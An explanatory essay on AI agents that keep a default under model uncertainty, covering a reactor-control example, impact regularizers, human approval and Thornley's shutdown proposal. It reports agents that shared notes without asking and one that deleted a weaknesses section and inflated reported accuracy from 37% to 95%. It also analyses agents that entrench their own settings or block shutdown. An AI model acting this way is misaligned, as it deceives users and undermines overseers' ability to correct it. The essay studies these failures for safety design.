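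Newer models have not always improved, however. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November. Google's models guess far less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

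One can combine these rates with the models' other scores to estimate what each does with 100 questions.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right answer does. The test's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which puts Carbon first. Opus would come first if the harm were less than about half the good, and Argon would come first only if the harm were more than about four times the good.

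These figures show how often a model abstains but not why. Under the main score, an agent with a single prior should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, while Bewley's agent would answer only if its chance of being right were above 50% under every prior. Argon's low rate fits a cautious agent of either kind. A model could also get a rate of zero by declining every question, so the rate is informative only alongside the number of right answers.

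## What a default-keeping artificial agent would do

Suppose a program controls the coolant flow to a chemical reactor. It follows a schedule, written by engineers, that adjusts the flow once an hour. The program has computed a new schedule that adjusts the flow every minute. It has three models of the reaction. Under model A, the reaction is very sensitive to temperature, so frequent adjustment helps a lot. Under model B, it is moderately sensitive. Under model C, it stabilizes on its own, and each adjustment disturbs it. The table shows the expected value of each option per day, in thousands of euros.

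| Option | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New schedule | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Present schedule | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Ask an engineer which schedule to use | 11.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Send no commands | −50 | −20 | 7 |

The third row assumes that the engineer knows which schedule is better and that asking costs 0.5.

### Three defaults

If the default is the present schedule, the program keeps it, because the new schedule and asking are both worse under model C. If the default is to ask, the program asks, because the new schedule is worse under model C and the present one is worse under the other two models. If the default is to send no commands, the program leaves the valve where it is, even though the reactor overheats under the other two models, because every alternative is worse under model C.

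Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is a safe default for a cleaning robot but would probably crash a car on a highway. They study agents that lose reward for departing from a baseline, which is often what would happen if the agent did nothing. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that one such baseline may make agents passive when safety requires them to act. Experts can instead write a default policy that they know is safe, but Lindner and colleagues note that this takes time and is not always feasible.

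A default that is bad under every model causes a different problem, because the unanimity rule excludes fewer options when the default is worse. Suppose sending no commands were worth only 3 under model C. Every other option would then beat it under every model, so the program could adopt the new schedule, which it rejects when the default is the present schedule.

### Asking a person

*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes two agents that should have asked the user before acting. One, running on GPT-4.1, had to share notes with someone the user hardly knew, and it left the access setting on "Full Access". The other, running on GPT-5, had to make sure a proposal was accepted. It deleted the section on weaknesses and raised the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%.

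Asking a person for help works only if someone has time to answer. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delays added to the congestion. In Fortune (2025), the vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman blamed the company's management of the fleet rather than the cars' software. Stanford CIS adds that some taxis were blocking others, so it mattered which ones the staff freed first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen taxis during an earthquake or fire.

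One event made many cars unsure at the same time. A company that hires only enough staff for an average day will therefore have too few in an emergency. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

People can also stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but automated review did at least as well as manual review on every measure Anthropic tested.

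The reactor program would also behave differently if the engineer carelessly approved whatever it proposed. Asking would then lead to the new schedule anyway, but reduce the value by 0.5. Adopting the new schedule directly would be better than asking under every model, so the program would adopt it without asking, even though it is still worse than the present schedule under model C.

### Too many models with too much in common

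The program adopts a change only if every model gives it a higher expected value than the default. Adding models therefore makes it more likely that one of them is right, but also more likely that one of them rules out a good change. If each of 50 models independently ranks a good change above the default with probability 0.95, all 50 do so only about 8% of the time. For the program to adopt 90% of good changes, each model would have to rank them above the default 99.8% of the time.

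The extra models may provide little protection in return. Suppose each model independently approves a bad change 20% of the time, and there is a 2% chance that an error common to all the models, such as data from a faulty thermometer, makes them all approve it.

| Rule | Good changes adopted | Bad changes adopted |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 95% | 21.6% |
| All of 3 models | 86% | 2.8% |
| All of 10 models | 60% | 2.0% |
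| All of 50 models | 8% | 2.0% |
| At least 45 of 50 models | 96% | 2.0% |

Adding more models cannot bring the last column below 2%, the chance of the shared error. Reducing the risk further requires a second thermometer or a model built on different data.

The program also loses the benefits of the good changes it rejects. Out of 100 good changes and 5 bad ones, a program with 50 models would adopt 78 fewer good changes than a program with three, and on average 0.04 fewer bad ones. Using 50 models is worthwhile only if a bad change does about 2,000 times as much harm as a good one does good. That might be true of an explosion but not of an inefficient cooling schedule.

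### Changing the default

A program that follows the unanimity rule has no general motive to escape its default. Rewriting the default is an act like any other, so the program does it only if the result is better under every model. But that can happen. Suppose the default is whatever the plant's settings file contains, and the program can also change how often the pipes are cleaned. Compared with the present settings, the two changes have these expected gains:

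| Change | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cooling schedule | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| New cleaning cycle | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 3 |

As with the two bets on H, the program rejects each change on its own but accepts the pair, so it enters both in the file and they become part of the default. If an engineer later asks it to reconsider them one at a time, the program keeps each of them, because removing the schedule loses 4 under model A and removing the cleaning cycle loses 5 under model C. *Why Not Subagents?* predicts this kind of commitment from agents with incomplete preferences. The program has not broken its rule, because every model predicts a gain from the pair. But the designers wanted it to fall back on settings that people had chosen, and the default now includes two that the program chose.

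The designers could prevent this by fixing the default at the last settings an engineer approved, but research on impact penalties suggests that fixed baselines cause other problems. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that if the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent interferes with changes that would have happened without it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts it back because the vase would have broken in the baseline.

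Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to make useful corrections. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it, even if the wind will otherwise knock over a vase inside. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) concludes that this comparison fails because it does not distinguish useful corrections from unwanted ones.

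A Bewley agent avoids both mistakes if it values the vases, because it compares expected values and does not value staying close to the default for its own sake. Closing the door is better under every model, and putting the vase back is worse. A fixed default is therefore less of a problem for this agent, though somebody still has to update it, because a schedule that engineers approved for last year's catalyst may be dangerous with this year's.

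### Large changes in small steps

A change that fails the unanimity rule can't pass in full by being split into steps. If each step raises expected value under every model, then so does the whole series, provided that the models stay the same. But splitting can block a change that would pass as a whole, as it does with the schedule and the cleaning cycle. It can also allow part of a change that would fail as a whole. If adjusting the flow every half hour is better than the present schedule under all three models, the program can adopt that step and leave out the rest.

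The result is different if the designers let the program ignore small losses, because these can add up, as they do under Faro's rule. If the program may accept any loss of up to 0.5, it cannot adopt the new schedule at once, but it can phase the schedule in over ten steps that each lose 0.2 under model C. The designers can prevent this by measuring losses against the last schedule an engineer approved rather than against yesterday's.

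### Thornley's proposal for shutdown

Suppose an engineer wants to switch the program off and run the plant by hand, which would earn 5 a day under every model. The models give different predictions about the reaction, but under each of them the program earns more than 5 a day with the present schedule. If the program values only earnings and can cheaply block the shutdown, it therefore prefers to block it under every model.

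Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is one possible "life" of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent may care how much the plant earns before a shutdown at noon, but it has no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends at midnight. A large enough bonus would make the agent prefer the ticket on H to 45, but no bonus can create a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

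This works only if the agent's preferences are incomplete. An agent with complete preferences could at best be indifferent between two shutdown times, so a slight improvement to the later one would give it a reason to resist the earlier one.

Thornley's agent chooses at random between options it has no preference between. That would be alarming if it chose at random whether to resist shutdown, but Thornley argues that a competent agent is never certain when it will be shut down, so its actions only change the probabilities of shutdown at different times. He proves that, under further conditions, the agent will not give anything up to change those probabilities.

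Thornley's example of a paperclip maker also works for a plant. If the program allows shutdown, it earns 1 in the first hour and has a 90% chance of being off after that. If it resists, it earns nothing in the first hour and has a 10% chance of being off after that. Either way, it earns 2 more if it is still running in the second hour. Resisting has higher expected earnings, 1.8 against 1.2. But Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown earns 1 instead of 0 if the program is shut down after the first hour, and 3 instead of 2 if it runs through the second, so the agent allows it.

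This resembles the unanimity rule, with shutdown times in place of priors. One difference is that a Bewley agent's indecision comes from uncertainty, and evidence may remove it, whereas Thornley's agent keeps its preference gaps whatever it learns. Thornley also rejects the inertia assumption, because some sets of options have no obvious status quo. When one option is better for an early shutdown and another for a late one, his agent adds up each option's utilities for the different shutdown times and picks the option with the larger total. Its preferences among the options it would meet in practice are therefore complete, and it would be able to decide on the cooling schedule.

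Thornley's agent avoids money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. Thornley argues that a designer only needs this behavior to be possible, whether or not it is rational.

Thornley concedes that under his proposal, an agent earning money for its user would steal $2 instead of working for $1, even if the theft made it likely that someone would shut it down before it could earn another $100. But he argues that people could then retrain it, since it would not resist. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that such agents give up too much performance. For example, if pressing a button would delay shutdown and let the agent collect more coins, an agent trained to be fully neutral about shutdown times would press it only half the time, however many coins were at stake.

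Training seems to change how models behave. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained four language models this way. In results they updated in October, the share of answers in which these models paid to influence their shutdown time was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Is the design worth having?

The best argument for a default-keeping agent is that it can be cautious without penalizing all uncertainty. Suppose a new pump is worth between 1 and 9 more per day than the old one, depending on the model. An agent that subtracted the spread of 8 from the midpoint of 5 would reject the pump. Bewley's agent installs it because it is better than the old one under every model.

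The design can also make an agent defer to people. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that something may be wrong. Suppose the program's default is to comply, and one of its models allows that the engineer may have noticed a dangerous leak. If resisting is worse under that model, the program complies, even if the plant is doing well under the others. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a related result about a robot that is learning what a person wants. When the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot remains under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the person's utility. They add that people choosing between options they cannot compare will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently next time.

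The strongest objection is that an agent can get much of this deference without incomplete preferences or a default. Suppose the reactor program gives each model a probability, with A and B equally likely, and maximizes expected value. It asks the engineer whenever the probability of model C is between 25% and 80%, because the answer then raises expected value by more than asking lowers it. It also never leaves the valve alone when two of three equally likely models predict overheating. Bewley's agent, by contrast, can turn down any number of good changes because of one implausible model, and its behavior depends on a default that somebody has to choose well.

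Weighting the models this way removes the paralysis, but the program then relies on probabilities that the designers may have no good basis for. Accepting a change when it is better than the default under at least 45 of 50 models does not require exact probabilities, and it works almost perfectly in the table. But the table assumes that when a model ranks a good change below the default, the error is random. If 49 models describe normal operation and one includes a runaway reaction, the decision may need to depend on that one model.

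The program would do better to require more agreement among its models when the possible loss is larger, much as Hill's agent demands more confidence at higher stakes. Trying the new schedule for a day risks €2,000 under model C, and the engineers can reverse it, so approval under the two more plausible models might be enough. A change that could damage the reactor would still need approval under every model. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) supports a similar distinction for language models that plan a route through a partly unknown environment. Planners that were free to guess used connections they had not observed in more than half of their plans, while cautious planners almost never did. The cautious planners needed more calls to the model, but according to the paper, these are probably worthwhile when failures are costly or irreversible, as in a laboratory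 procedure.
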